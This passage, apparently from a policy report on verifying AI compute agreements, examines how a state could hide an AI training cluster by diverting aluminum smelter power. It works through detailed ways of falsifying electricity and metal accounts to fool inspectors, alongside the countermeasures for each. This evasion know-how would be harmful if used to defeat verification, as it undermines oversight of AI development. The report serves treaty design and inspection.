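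The power station may be easier to check than the smelter. For plants with suitable cooling towers or chimneys, Climate TRACE estimates generation from the size of the water vapor plume, using models trained on reported generation in the United States, Europe and Australia. This could give an inspector an independent estimate of how much electricity a smelter's own power station generates. But the average error for a power plant is 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Assuming a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, supplying a 100 MW cluster would release about 790,000 tonnes a year, which is less than the average error.

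### Heat from the potline and the cluster

Thermal images might reveal more about a smelter than output estimates do. Nuclear researchers have tried them on uranium enrichment, another industry that uses a lot of electricity indoors. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, whose largest buildings each covered about 13 hectares. Heat from the equipment typically made the roofs 10 to 15 °C warmer than the surrounding air, enough for a satellite to show that the plant was running.

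Smaller changes were much harder to see. One of the three main buildings looked cooler than its neighbors in 1994, after the operator had shut down 85% to 90% of its equipment, but Bernstein did not consider the evidence conclusive. A wind of 15 miles per hour could lower the apparent roof temperature by about 15 °C, and sunlight could raise it by 10 to 15 °C. Only 50 of about 200 archived images covering ten years were usable.

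If a potline roof were also 10 to 15 °C above the air temperature, a 12.5% drop in heat would cool it by less than 2 °C. That is close to the satellites' resolution of 0.5 to 1 °C and smaller than the effects of weather. An inspector would have a better chance of detecting the drop if the operator closed 45 neighboring cells, because one stretch of roof would then be cooler than the rest. The operator could avoid creating a cooler stretch by closing cells throughout the line or by lowering the current. Bernstein warns that a country might hide a plant's heat, and suggests using thermal images mainly to decide when to inspect.

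The cluster would produce more heat than the potline lost. Closing 12.5% of the reference smelter's cells would cut waste heat by about 48 MW, while nearly all of the cluster's 100 MW would become heat. The cluster's heat would come from a building that used to be cool or from new cooling equipment. An inspector could therefore compare recent images of the whole site with older ones and ask about any new source of heat. If the operator cooled the chips with river water, however, much less of this heat might be visible.

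## What happened when metal plants gave up power or housed computers

Smelters have openly given up hundreds of megawatts because electricity was scarce or another user would pay more for it. These cases help test whether losing power would show in a smelter's output and whether outsiders would notice computers on its site.

### Tiwai Point's power cuts

The Tiwai Point smelter is New Zealand's largest electricity user, with a load of 572 MW, according to the Electricity Authority's *The Tiwai Point smelter demand response in winter 2024*. In May 2024 its operator, New Zealand Aluminium Smelters (NZAS), signed agreements that let two of its suppliers, Meridian Energy and Contact Energy, pay it to use less electricity. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS Sign Long Term Contracts* lists four reduction options, from 25 to 185 MW.

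Low rainfall and declining gas production left the country short of electricity that winter, and Meridian soon used the agreement. The table shows the cuts, including one that the companies arranged for the following year.

| Period | Cut | Share of normal load |
|---|---|---|
| From June 22, 2024 | 50 MW | 9% |
| From August 19, 2024 | 185 MW | 32% |
| August 23 to September 10, 2024 | 205 MW | 36% |
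| March 10 to August 31, 2025 (planned) | 50 MW | 9% |

Meridian called for the 185 MW reduction on July 21, and NZAS announced that it would start in early August, according to Carbon News' *Tiwai increases demand response* (2024). The smelter took about four weeks from the call to reach the full reduction. It then agreed to give up another 20 MW, beyond what its contract required, according to RNZ's *Tiwai Point smelter agrees to further cut in energy use* (2024).

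The Electricity Authority estimates that the smelter saved 330 GWh between June 10 and September 30, an average of 122 MW. At the reference intensity of 14 MWh/t, that electricity would have made about 23,600 tonnes of aluminum, or 21% of what a smelter drawing 572 MW would produce in the same period. At 15 to 16 MWh/t, it would have made 20,600 to 22,000 tonnes.

The regulator's account gives electricity use but no tonnages, so it does not directly confirm this loss. However, the smelter's gradual recovery is good evidence that the loss was large. With the cell voltages assumed for the reference smelter, an operator could free 36% of the power by lowering the current about 25%, but the cells would probably become too cold within days. NZAS almost certainly shut down many cells instead. The NZ Herald described the smelter as "progressively restarting affected production" after the cut.

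The smelter expected to return to full output in mid-April 2025, more than six months after the cuts ended. Before output fully recovered, Meridian Energy arranged to keep 50 MW of the reduction in place until the end of August. Meridian expected the final restart to take another 86 days, until late November.

The smelter could therefore have lost more metal during the recovery than during the original cut. If it kept to this schedule and its load rose in a straight line from 185 MW below normal at the start of October 2024 to 50 MW below normal in March, it would have used about 710 GWh less than normal after September, more than twice the 330 GWh it had already saved. At 14 MWh/t, the loss over the whole period would be about 74,000 tonnes.

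An operator who closed cells to power a hidden cluster would face the same slow recovery. Switching off the cluster before an inspection would not make up the lost production, and output would stay low for months.

### If the power had gone to computers

The 205 MW that Tiwai Point gave up could have run roughly 113,000 to 131,000 H100s. With the measurement errors assumed for the reference smelter, the detection threshold at a 572 MW smelter would be about 43 MW. An inspector with accurate monthly records would almost certainly have noticed if NZAS had diverted the 205 MW to a cluster, and would probably have noticed a diversion of 50 MW.

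An annual balance would detect the smaller diversion less reliably. A cluster that drew 50 MW from March 10 to August 31 would average 24 MW over the year. That is just above the alarm level of about 22 MW, so the balance would trigger an alarm only 57% of the time.

The real cuts differed from a diversion because the smelter's electricity use fell along with its metal output. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS Demand Response Agreement Winter 2024*, which is separate from the long-term contracts, defines the smelter's consumption at a single point on the national grid and uses half-hour periods. If NZAS had closed cells and sent their electricity to computers behind that point, the load would not have fallen and Meridian would not have received the reduction it was paying for.

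This kind of contract gives an outside company a financial reason to check the smelter's electricity use, but it helps only if the operator sells a reduction in that use. An operator that wanted the power for a hidden cluster would keep drawing it, and the meter would not show whether computers or smelting cells were using it.

Supply contracts are a poor substitute for meter readings because one contract may cover only part of a smelter's electricity. The Tiwai Point smelter buys from three companies, and only three-quarters of each cut comes off its contract with Meridian. When the smelter gave up 185 MW, Meridian's contracted supply fell by only 138.75 MW, according to Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS agree further 20MW reduction* (2024). An inspector who subtracted only Meridian's reduction from the smelter's normal load would overestimate its use by about 46 MW, more than enough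 to cause a false alarm.

### False alarms from honest curtailment

How often a curtailment would cause a false alarm depends mostly on which electricity figure the inspector uses. If the inspector compares electricity use and metal output from the same period, false alarms would come mainly from equipment that keeps running when cells close, such as fans and pollution controls. The reference smelter uses 5% of its electricity outside the cells. The table shows what an inspector might find during the 205 MW cut at Tiwai Point, assuming the same share there.

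| Electricity figure used | Unexplained electricity | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading, if other equipment slows in proportion to output | 0 MW | 5% |
| Meter reading, if half of the other equipment's load stays constant | 5 MW | 16% |
| Meter reading, if all of it stays constant | 11 MW | 37% |
| Normal load of 572 MW | 205 MW | Nearly 100% |

An inspector could avoid most of these alarms by estimating the constant load separately. The electricity used to warm up restarted cells would add another error. Assuming each cell takes three days to warm up at full power, restarting 205 MW of cells in one month would leave about 20 MW unexplained that month. The same electricity would average about 3 MW if spread over the restart that Tiwai Point originally planned.

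Outdated figures would cause larger errors. On the straight-line schedule above, Tiwai Point would have used about 650 GWh less in 2024 than at full load. An inspector who compared 2023 electricity use with 2024 metal output would find about 74 MW of unexplained demand. A regulator could cause this mistake even with accurate figures if it released electricity and production data at different times.

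The difference between contracted and used electricity also matters at plants that close entirely. Bell's *From smelters to servers* describes a smelter at Wenatchee, in Washington State, that Alcoa stopped running in 2015. In 2018 the company still paid $62.4 million under its electricity supply agreement. An inspector who treated a power contract as proof of electricity use could suspect a hidden cluster at a plant that was using very little power.

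Captive power can cause the opposite mistake. Alcoa's former Tennessee smelter had four dams of its own, with a combined capacity of about 366 MW and dedicated transmission lines. It also bought power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility. The smelter could make 291,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which would take about 465 MW at 14 MWh/t. If the dams ran at full capacity, the utility would supply only the remaining 99 MW, and an inspector who counted only that electricity would calculate an impossibly low 3 MWh/t.

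Inefficient cells can also cause false alarms. Bell gives an intensity of roughly 15 to 16 MWh/t for two American smelters that have since closed, Hawesville in Kentucky and New Madrid in Missouri. If a smelter like these drew 482 MW and the inspector expected 14 MWh/t, the inspector would find 32 to 60 MW unexplained every year. Using the plant's own past intensity as the baseline would avoid this error.

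### Why American smelter sites became data centers

Computing companies can afford to pay much more for electricity than smelters can. iFeng's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, cites estimates from a center at SAFE, an American energy policy group. A new US smelter would need electricity at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete internationally, while a data center could still operate at about $115. At the reference intensity, paying $115 instead of $40 would add about $1,050 to the cost of each tonne of aluminum.

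The price difference gives smelter owners a commercial reason to host computers, even if no government wants to hide them. A year's supply of 100 MW would be worth about $66 million more at the data center price than at the smelter price. An unexplained gap could come from an owner quietly selling power to cryptocurrency miners, so an inspector would still have to find out what the machines were doing.

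Closed smelters are especially attractive sites for computing because they already have grid connections. Three American sites show how much power can shift from metal production to computing.

| Site | End of aluminum production | Power capacity | New use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, Texas | Cuts began in 2008, permanent closure in 2017 | 700 MW | Bitcoin mining and data centers |
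| Massena East, New York | 2014 | 435 MW, with 635 MW planned | Bitcoin mining, with a data center proposed |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | 482 MW | Data center under construction |

Their existing capacity adds up to about 1.6 GW, twice the load of the reference smelter.

### Rockdale

Cryptocurrency companies openly announced their plans for the Rockdale site. Texas Standard's *Rockdale* reported that Bitmain, a Chinese cryptocurrency company, planned to move into the old smelter and create 400 jobs. In November 2019 the Rockdale Municipal Development District (2019) confirmed that another company, Whinstone, was building a data center in the town for blockchain, video rendering and AI. Its construction contracts covered 1 GW of electrical capacity, of which the first phase was to use 300 MW.

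The bitcoin miner Riot Platforms now owns the Rockdale site and is converting it for AI. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Riot intends to make all 700 MW available to data center tenants over time. Riot has leased 50 MW of computing capacity to the chip company AMD and delivered the first half (Riot Platforms, 2026). In August it announced a 20-year lease of another 191 MW, with the first 96 MW due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

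Riot disclosed the size, expected revenue and delivery dates of the second tenant's lease, but described the tenant only as a leading frontier AI lab. Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). For an inspector checking an AI agreement, the tenant's identity would matter as much as the amount of power leased.

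### Hawesville

The public could follow the conversion at Hawesville before it was complete. In February, Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) announced the sale of the site to the data center developer TeraWulf. In March, TeraWulf agreed to buy electricity through the local utilities, and in April one of them, Big Rivers, filed the contract with the state regulator.

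The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Case Filings for* (2026) shows that the regulator then opened an investigation in May and allowed the state's attorney general to take part. The utilities answered questions about the contract, and residents could comment at a public meeting on July 27. The regulator approved the contract on August 21, despite what News From The States described as strong local concerns about the environment and electricity bills.

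TeraWulf (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease. The site will draw up to 482 MW and support about 370 MW of computing hardware, so its total power is about 1.3 times that of the hardware, between Epoch AI's usual allowances of 1.2 and 1.4.

The construction figures suggest what the operator of a hidden cluster would have to conceal besides its electricity use. TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on buildings and site infrastructure, employ 800 to 1,000 construction workers and keep about 95 permanent staff. Anthropic will spend about another $10 billion on computing equipment. If these amounts scaled with power, a 100 MW cluster would need about $2.1 billion of equipment, 170 to 210 construction workers and 20 permanent staff, not counting the tenant's employees. Using existing buildings could reduce the construction work, but the operator would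 still have to bring the chips and electrical equipment to the site.

Big Rivers, the Hawesville smelter's utility, estimates that it lost about $40 million in transmission revenue after production stopped in 2022. An inspector could therefore have confirmed the lost load from the utility's records, without asking the smelter's owner. This check would not work if a smelter closed only some of its cells and used their power for a computing cluster, because it would keep paying for the same amount of electricity.

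### Massena

The former Massena East smelter housed bitcoin miners for years before its owner agreed to sell it. Alcoa closed the last two potlines in 2014, removing 84,000 tonnes of annual capacity. North Country Collocation Services began mining bitcoin in the plant in 2017, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026), and the operation has since more than quadrupled in size.

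NYDIG, a bitcoin company, now wants to build a 635 MW data center there. The site can already use up to 435 MW, and iFeng reports that NYDIG has applied for another 200 MW. In April 2026, Alcoa's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was close to selling the site to NYDIG (*Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site*). In October, Alcoa agreed to sell part of the site for up to $315 million to a data center company it did not name.

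Local opposition has drawn a lot of attention to the proposal. In September, so many people came to a town meeting about it that some had to stand outside. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reported that the town board voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium, but that New York had already paused permits in July for data centers that use 50 MW or more. *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reported that the state's pause had frozen the Massena project.

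Massena also shows why an inspector needs separate records for each plant. Alcoa still makes aluminum at Massena West, next to the closed smelter. If an inspector divided the two sites' combined electricity use by the metal made at Massena West, the bitcoin miners' consumption would appear as unexplained electricity. If the inspector had records only for Massena West, that consumption would not appear at all.

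### What the public cases leave out

The conversions were easy to see partly because the companies needed permits, electricity contracts and investors. A government hiding a cluster could keep its applications secret or exempt the project from public review. The American sites had also stopped making aluminum before the computers arrived. An inspector who found hundreds of megawatts going to a smelter that made no metal would know without an intensity calculation that something else was using the power.

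Diversion would be harder to detect at a smelter that kept most of its potlines running. Tiwai Point shows that a working smelter can give up a third of its power, but NZAS and its suppliers announced the cuts. The case therefore does not show whether an inspector could detect a similar loss if the operator falsified the output figures, or recognize a diversion if the operator falsely blamed a power shortage.

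The cases also cannot show how common secret diversions are, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. China's illegal induction furnaces stayed out of the statistics for years until inspectors visited them, so failing to find a smelter that had supplied a hidden cluster would be weak evidence that none had.

Suppose five smelters like the reference plant each diverted 10 MW and inspectors tested each one once. Each test would have a 14% chance of setting off an alarm. If errors were independent across plants, the chance of all five escaping detection would be 0.86⁵, or about 47%. Without the tests, a plant would be caught only if someone reported it or found the computers another way.

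## How a plant could make false accounts agree

An operator who expects inspectors to divide electricity use by metal output can choose figures that give a normal ratio. The operator can do this in at least five ways, which differ in cost and in whether anyone outside the operator's control holds evidence of the falsification.

### Undeclared efficiency

Suppose a smelter makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year and declares 14.5 MWh/t but needs only 12.5. The difference frees

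(14.5 − 12.5) × 500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114 MW,

enough for roughly 63,000 to 73,000 H100s. No metal is missing. The smelter really sells 500,000 tonnes and buys the alumina to make them, so trade records and the alumina balance both support its account. Faraday's law doesn't help either, because the declared current and number of cells are true.

Whether a smelter could do this depends on what the 12.5 MWh/t covers. If it covers the whole site, the cells would have to run at about 11.8 MWh/t, which Hydro expected only from its experimental cells. If it covers only the cells, the technology exists, since Hydro built its pilot plant at Karmøy to run at 12.3 MWh/t. The smelter would then declare about 15.2 MWh/t for the whole site. That would look ordinary outside China but not in China, where the government wants plants that use more than about 13.35 MWh/t to upgrade or close.

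An operator could make the improvement gradually inside an old plant. In 2018, Engineering News' *Aluminium maker Norsk Hydro to boost output, cut energy costs* reported that Hydro planned to fit all or part of the Karmøy technology to every cell it owned within five to six years. A smelter that did the same and kept declaring its old electricity use per tonne might look unchanged from outside.

The operator would have to pay for the new cells. Hydro's 60-cell pilot plant cost 4.6 billion Norwegian kroner, although later plants would probably cost less per cell. The operator would also give up the savings on its electricity bill. AlCircle's *AI in aluminium smelters* estimates that a 1% cut in electricity per tonne saves a one-million-tonne smelter $4 million to $5 million a year. At that rate, the electricity hidden here would be worth about $30 million a year.

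The false figure would show up in the cell voltage. Taking both intensities as cell figures, and assuming 94% current efficiency:

- 12.5 MWh/t requires 12.5 × 0.94 ÷ 2.98 = 3.94 volts per cell
- 14.5 MWh/t requires 14.5 × 0.94 ÷ 2.98 = 4.57 volts per cell

The difference adds up to about 228 volts across the reference smelter's 362 cells, which at 500,000 amperes is the missing 114 MW. Inspectors could expose the deception by measuring the line's voltage and current with their own instruments. The operator might raise the anodes during the visit to push the voltage up to the declared level. But the cells would then give off about a third more heat, which could melt the frozen ledge that protects their walls, so the operator could not hold the voltage there for long. To catch this, inspectors could leave a sealed voltmeter in place for a few weeks.

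The operator's own voltage records are weaker evidence, because an operator who falsifies the intensity can falsify them too. Without an independent measurement, inspectors would have to rely on knowing the type of cell, when the operator last rebuilt it and who supplied the parts. A high declared intensity at a plant with modern cells would justify a visit, but it would not prove diversion, since a badly run modern cell also wastes power.

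### Bought or remelted metal

A smelter that overstates its output would have less metal to deliver than it declared, but it could buy the difference. The reference smelter would close 12.5% of its cells, make 437,400 tonnes, buy 62,600 tonnes of ingots or scrap, and sell all 500,000 tonnes as its own production. Its deliveries to customers, export records and yard stock would all match its declaration.

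This adds little to the cost of the diversion because the operator buys and sells at roughly the same market price. The extra expense is mostly transport, traders' fees and melting. Melting aluminum takes about 0.3 MWh/t in theory, so remelting all 62,600 tonnes would take about 2 MW.

The alumina balance is the best evidence against a plant's false accounts, because an outside supplier's records would still show deliveries 121,000 tonnes short of the alumina needed for the declared output.

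The metal purchases may also appear in customs data, which Wasil and colleagues suggest using to track components for large computing sites. Inspectors could check the same data for ingots and scrap arriving at a company that is supposed to make its own metal. But in China, which makes 45 million tonnes of aluminum a year, an operator could probably buy 62,600 tonnes through several traders without attracting attention. Chemical tests would catch some remelted scrap, which often contains copper, magnesium or other alloying metals, but would be less useful against ingots from another smelter. Inspectors would do better to weigh the liquid metal as it leaves the cells, before the operator can mix anything into it.

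### An announced cut in production

The operator could instead report its lower output truthfully but give a false reason for it, so that the drop would not raise suspicion. It might blame a drought or a failed transformer for shutting down 12.5% of its cells, but keep drawing the same power and send those cells' share to the cluster.

This costs the operator the full value of the lost metal, but the excuse could last a long time. Tiwai Point's planned recovery ran for more than a year after its deepest cut ended. At the rate calculated earlier for H100s, a 100 MW cluster would reach even the highest proposed training limit, 10²⁷ operations, in less than seven months.

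Readings from a meter outside the operator's control would be strong evidence against the story, because a real cut reduces the load. If 45 cells have closed but the meter still shows 799 MW, something else is using the power. Electricity bills are much weaker evidence. Alcoa kept paying for power at Wenatchee after the smelter there had stopped, so continued payments may only mean that the operator can't get out of its contract.

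A government could also give a partly true explanation. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) presents the sale of a Kentucky smelter as part of a race for cheap power. Because such sales are now widely known, a government could announce that a smelter was leasing its spare power to an ordinary data center. The electricity and metal figures would agree, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

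### Captive power outside the utility's records

A smelter with its own power station can generate electricity for a cluster and leave that electricity out of its accounts. If the station has spare capacity, the smelter makes as much metal as before and pays only for the extra fuel.

The Chinese company Weiqiao left electricity out of its accounts on a large scale, although nobody has suggested that it was powering computers. Weiqiao had grown into the world's largest aluminum producer and owned about 14.4 GW of coal-fired capacity in one prefecture of Shandong province, according to Slater's *Coal power and privilege*. The national grid company did not carry this power, so officials depended on Weiqiao to report it. In late 2015 they found that the company had misreported both its coal and its electricity use.

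The correction raised reported electricity use in China's non-ferrous metals sector by 25% for 2015, while industrial production rose by less than 7%. If actual electricity use grew no faster than production, the earlier figures omitted at least 14% of the sector's use. Slater thinks new carbon reporting rules may have exposed the discrepancy by requiring large companies to report emissions, which officials could compare with electricity use.

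Fuel is therefore the natural record to check. If a station is 35% efficient and coal supplies 24 GJ per tonne, powering a 100 MW cluster would take about 375,000 tonnes of coal a year. A station built only for the reference smelter would then burn 12.5% more coal than smelting required, and inspectors who weighed the deliveries would probably notice. Weiqiao's stations generated about 11.5 GW, roughly 80% of their capacity, so the same cluster would have added less than 1% to their coal use. Fuel records are too inaccurate to show such a small increase. Inspectors would need meters on the generators and on the lines leaving them, including those to the local homes and businesses that also bought Weiqiao's power.

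Similar arrangements existed elsewhere. Slater counted at least 26.4 GW of coal capacity belonging to aluminum companies in the North China grid region alone.

### Small diversions at many plants

A government could also keep the gap at each plant too small to notice. If it diverted 10 MW from each of ten smelters like the reference plant, each smelter would have only a 14% chance of setting off the annual alarm. Adding the balances together would help only if the plants' errors were independent.

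Splitting the chips among several sites makes training harder, because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the largest models that developers had trained this way used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. But those developers relied on the ordinary internet, while a government could build its own fiber network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW run across sites beside 23 existing gas power plants, linked by 4,800 km of fiber, is technically feasible. Diverting 10 MW from each of ten smelters would supply a hundredth of that power.

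Even slow connections between sites may not reliably prevent distributed training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training above most regulatory thresholds with only 16 H100-equivalents at each site and consumer internet connections. Sixteen H100s draw less than 30 kW, too little to detect in any smelter's electricity balance.

The main drawback of spreading out across more sites is that more people know. Assuming a 5% chance each year that an employee or contractor exposes any given site, the chance that at least one of ten sites is exposed in a year is about 40%. Chip records and informants would therefore be stronger evidence than the plants' electricity accounts.

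### Whether the lost metal would deter a state

An operator can divert power saved through undeclared efficiency without losing any metal, but closing cells to free 100 MW cuts the reference smelter's output by 62,600 tonnes a year. 每日经济新闻's *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (2026) gives a London Metal Exchange price of $2,838.50 a tonne on December 1, so a year's lost metal would be worth about $178 million. 第一财经's *LME三个月期铝跌超3%* (2026) reported $2,761.50 a week earlier, which would put the loss at $173 million.

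The net loss is smaller because the smelter also spends less on alumina, anodes and other materials. AlCircle puts electricity at 35% of a smelter's operating costs. If the smelter normally broke even and could avoid all its other costs on the missing tonnes, the diversion would cost it about $62 million a year. But it would still have to pay most of its staff, so the loss would fall between the two figures.

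The cluster costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large American AI data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the initial investment at $44 million per megawatt of server power. Of the 100 MW, 71 to 83 MW would reach the servers.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lost metal, at full market value | $178 million a year |
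| Lost metal, after the largest plausible savings | $62 million a year |
| Owning and running the cluster | $610 million to $710 million a year |
| Building and equipping the cluster | $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion |

Even at full market value, the lost metal would add only 25% to 29% to the cluster's annual cost. Aluminum would have to sell for about $9,700 to $11,300 a tonne, more than three times its current price, for the lost revenue to match the cost of the computing. These figures use American costs. A government using its own chips might pay less or more, but only a very large difference would change the conclusion.

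Starting a data center sooner might also be worth more than the lost aluminum. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. That is nearly three years of the revenue a smelter would lose by diverting that much power. Lost revenue is therefore unlikely to deter a state that could start a year earlier by using a smelter's grid connection, especially if it saw the cluster as a matter of national security.

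### When the state controls the records

The most serious objection to output accounting is that one government may control the smelter, the utility and the statistics office, and can then make their figures agree. Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring, but in this case the utility would be helping to hide the diversion.

Suppose the smelter truthfully reports its reduced output and the utility leaves the cluster's electricity out of the smelter's records, so the smelter's electricity use per tonne looks normal. The utility still has to account for 0.876 TWh that it generated but did not record as sold. If the grid carries 100 TWh a year, the utility could report transmission losses of 6.9% instead of 6%, and the statistics office would then publish totals that match.

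Supporters of the check can reply that a government does not control its foreign suppliers, its customers or other countries' customs offices, and cannot stop satellites from photographing its plants. An agreement could use all of these sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official accounts with images of data centers in Ajman and Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would forbid governments from deliberately hiding violations from satellites and other remote sensing, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers, including suppliers and contractors who report false declarations.

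This reply works well against false claims about metal but poorly against false claims about electricity, because the foreign records cover alumina and aluminum, which the smelter reports truthfully in most of these schemes.

| Deception | What foreign trade records would show | Evidence a state would find hardest to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared efficiency | Nothing unusual | Inspectors' own voltage measurements |
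| Bought or remelted metal | Too little alumina, unexplained metal imports | Foreign suppliers' and customs records |
| Announced cut | Nothing unusual | Inspectors' own meter on the grid connection |
| Captive power | Nothing, unless the plant imports its fuel | Inspectors' meters at the power station |
| Small diversions | Gaps too small to notice | Chip records and informants |

A government that understood the check would probably falsify the electricity figures rather than invent metal output or buy metal. Foreign records would still help prevent the simplest deception, but they could not replace measurements inside the country.

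### What a visit could settle

Scher and colleagues expect a site to be straightforward to inspect once someone has found that it uses unusually high power. Under their draft, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access after the agreement's council approved an inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

A day is not long enough to remove a 100 MW cluster. At eight chips to a server, 55,000 to 64,000 H100s would mean removing about 7,000 to 8,000 servers, along with their cabling and cooling. Scher and colleagues also note that a data center is obvious from inside. The operator could switch the chips off, but the grid meter would record a sudden 100 MW drop just after the council called for the inspection.

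Inspectors would need access to every building and would have to follow each large cable from the substation, since the cluster could be in a warehouse several kilometers away. Baker and colleagues describe how the IAEA checks a plant against its design information, a practice that could help rule out hidden rooms in AI data centers. Inspectors could do the same at a smelter. They could also count the working cells, measure the line voltage, weigh a day's metal and check whether the electricity used matched the metal produced.

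Inspectors would learn less from a visit if the operator had already removed the cluster. Empty rooms, large transformers and disconnected cooling pipes would suggest that a cluster had been there, but would not show what the chips had trained or where the operator had sent the model. Finding chips would not show what they were computing either.

A government could also block the visit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every inspection requires the council's consensus, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own smelters. The draft also allows at most 20 inspections a year in any country. The five false alarms expected from annual tests of 100 smelters would fit within that limit, but the 60 expected from monthly tests would exceed it, even if inspectors visited no other kind of site.

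Companies would object too, because the measurements that expose undeclared efficiency also reveal a smelter's power costs. A company that has invested in better cells would not want its competitors to know how they perform. The objection is reasonable, but agreements have dealt with similar ones. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the host country approve individual inspectors and would limit what they could pass on. Inspectors at a smelter could keep the voltage readings on site and report only whether unexplained electricity exceeded an agreed level.

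Resistance to an outside review is also poor evidence of a hidden cluster. In 2017, a short-seller called Emerson accused China Hongqiao, Weiqiao's listed aluminum company, of underreporting the cost of its self-generated power by 11.7 billion yuan, according to South China Morning Post's *China Hongqiao fights short-seller Emerson’s allegations of ‘profit inflation’*. Hongqiao disputed this. South China Morning Post's *China Hongqiao files court action to block negative research by Emerson Analytics* reports that its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned after the two could not agree on whether an independent review was needed. The industry association told the ministry that American interests were behind the accusations, according to Slater. A request to search for secret AI chips would probably provoke a stronger response than this dispute over profits did.

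Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but they warn that these may limit verification before the technology does. This seems likely at smelters, where a voltmeter could expose a hidden 114 MW, but inspectors would need the government's permission to connect it.

### Moving the cluster elsewhere

A government that expected inspections at smelters could build its cluster beside its own power station. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to supply a large cluster covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* suggests that a state could also hide the cluster in a mine, power it off-grid and pass off the construction as mining. The equipment would be much easier to maintain there than under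 the sea.

If the computing moved, the new site would need its own generators and fuel. A gas-fired station supplying 100 MW would burn about 6.3 million GJ of gas a year, assuming 50% efficiency. A pipeline company might notice the new supply, or satellite images might show it. If building the station took a year longer than connecting to a smelter, the delay alone could cost more than $500 million by the Carnegie estimate.

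Those costs would matter less to a government that already had a suitable power station. The coal plants owned by aluminum companies are an obvious choice because they already burn large amounts of fuel. If inspectors checked only smelters that buy power from the grid, the government might move a cluster to a smelter with its own generators. Inspectors would have to meter captive power stations as well, including those at steelworks, chemical plants and other industrial sites.
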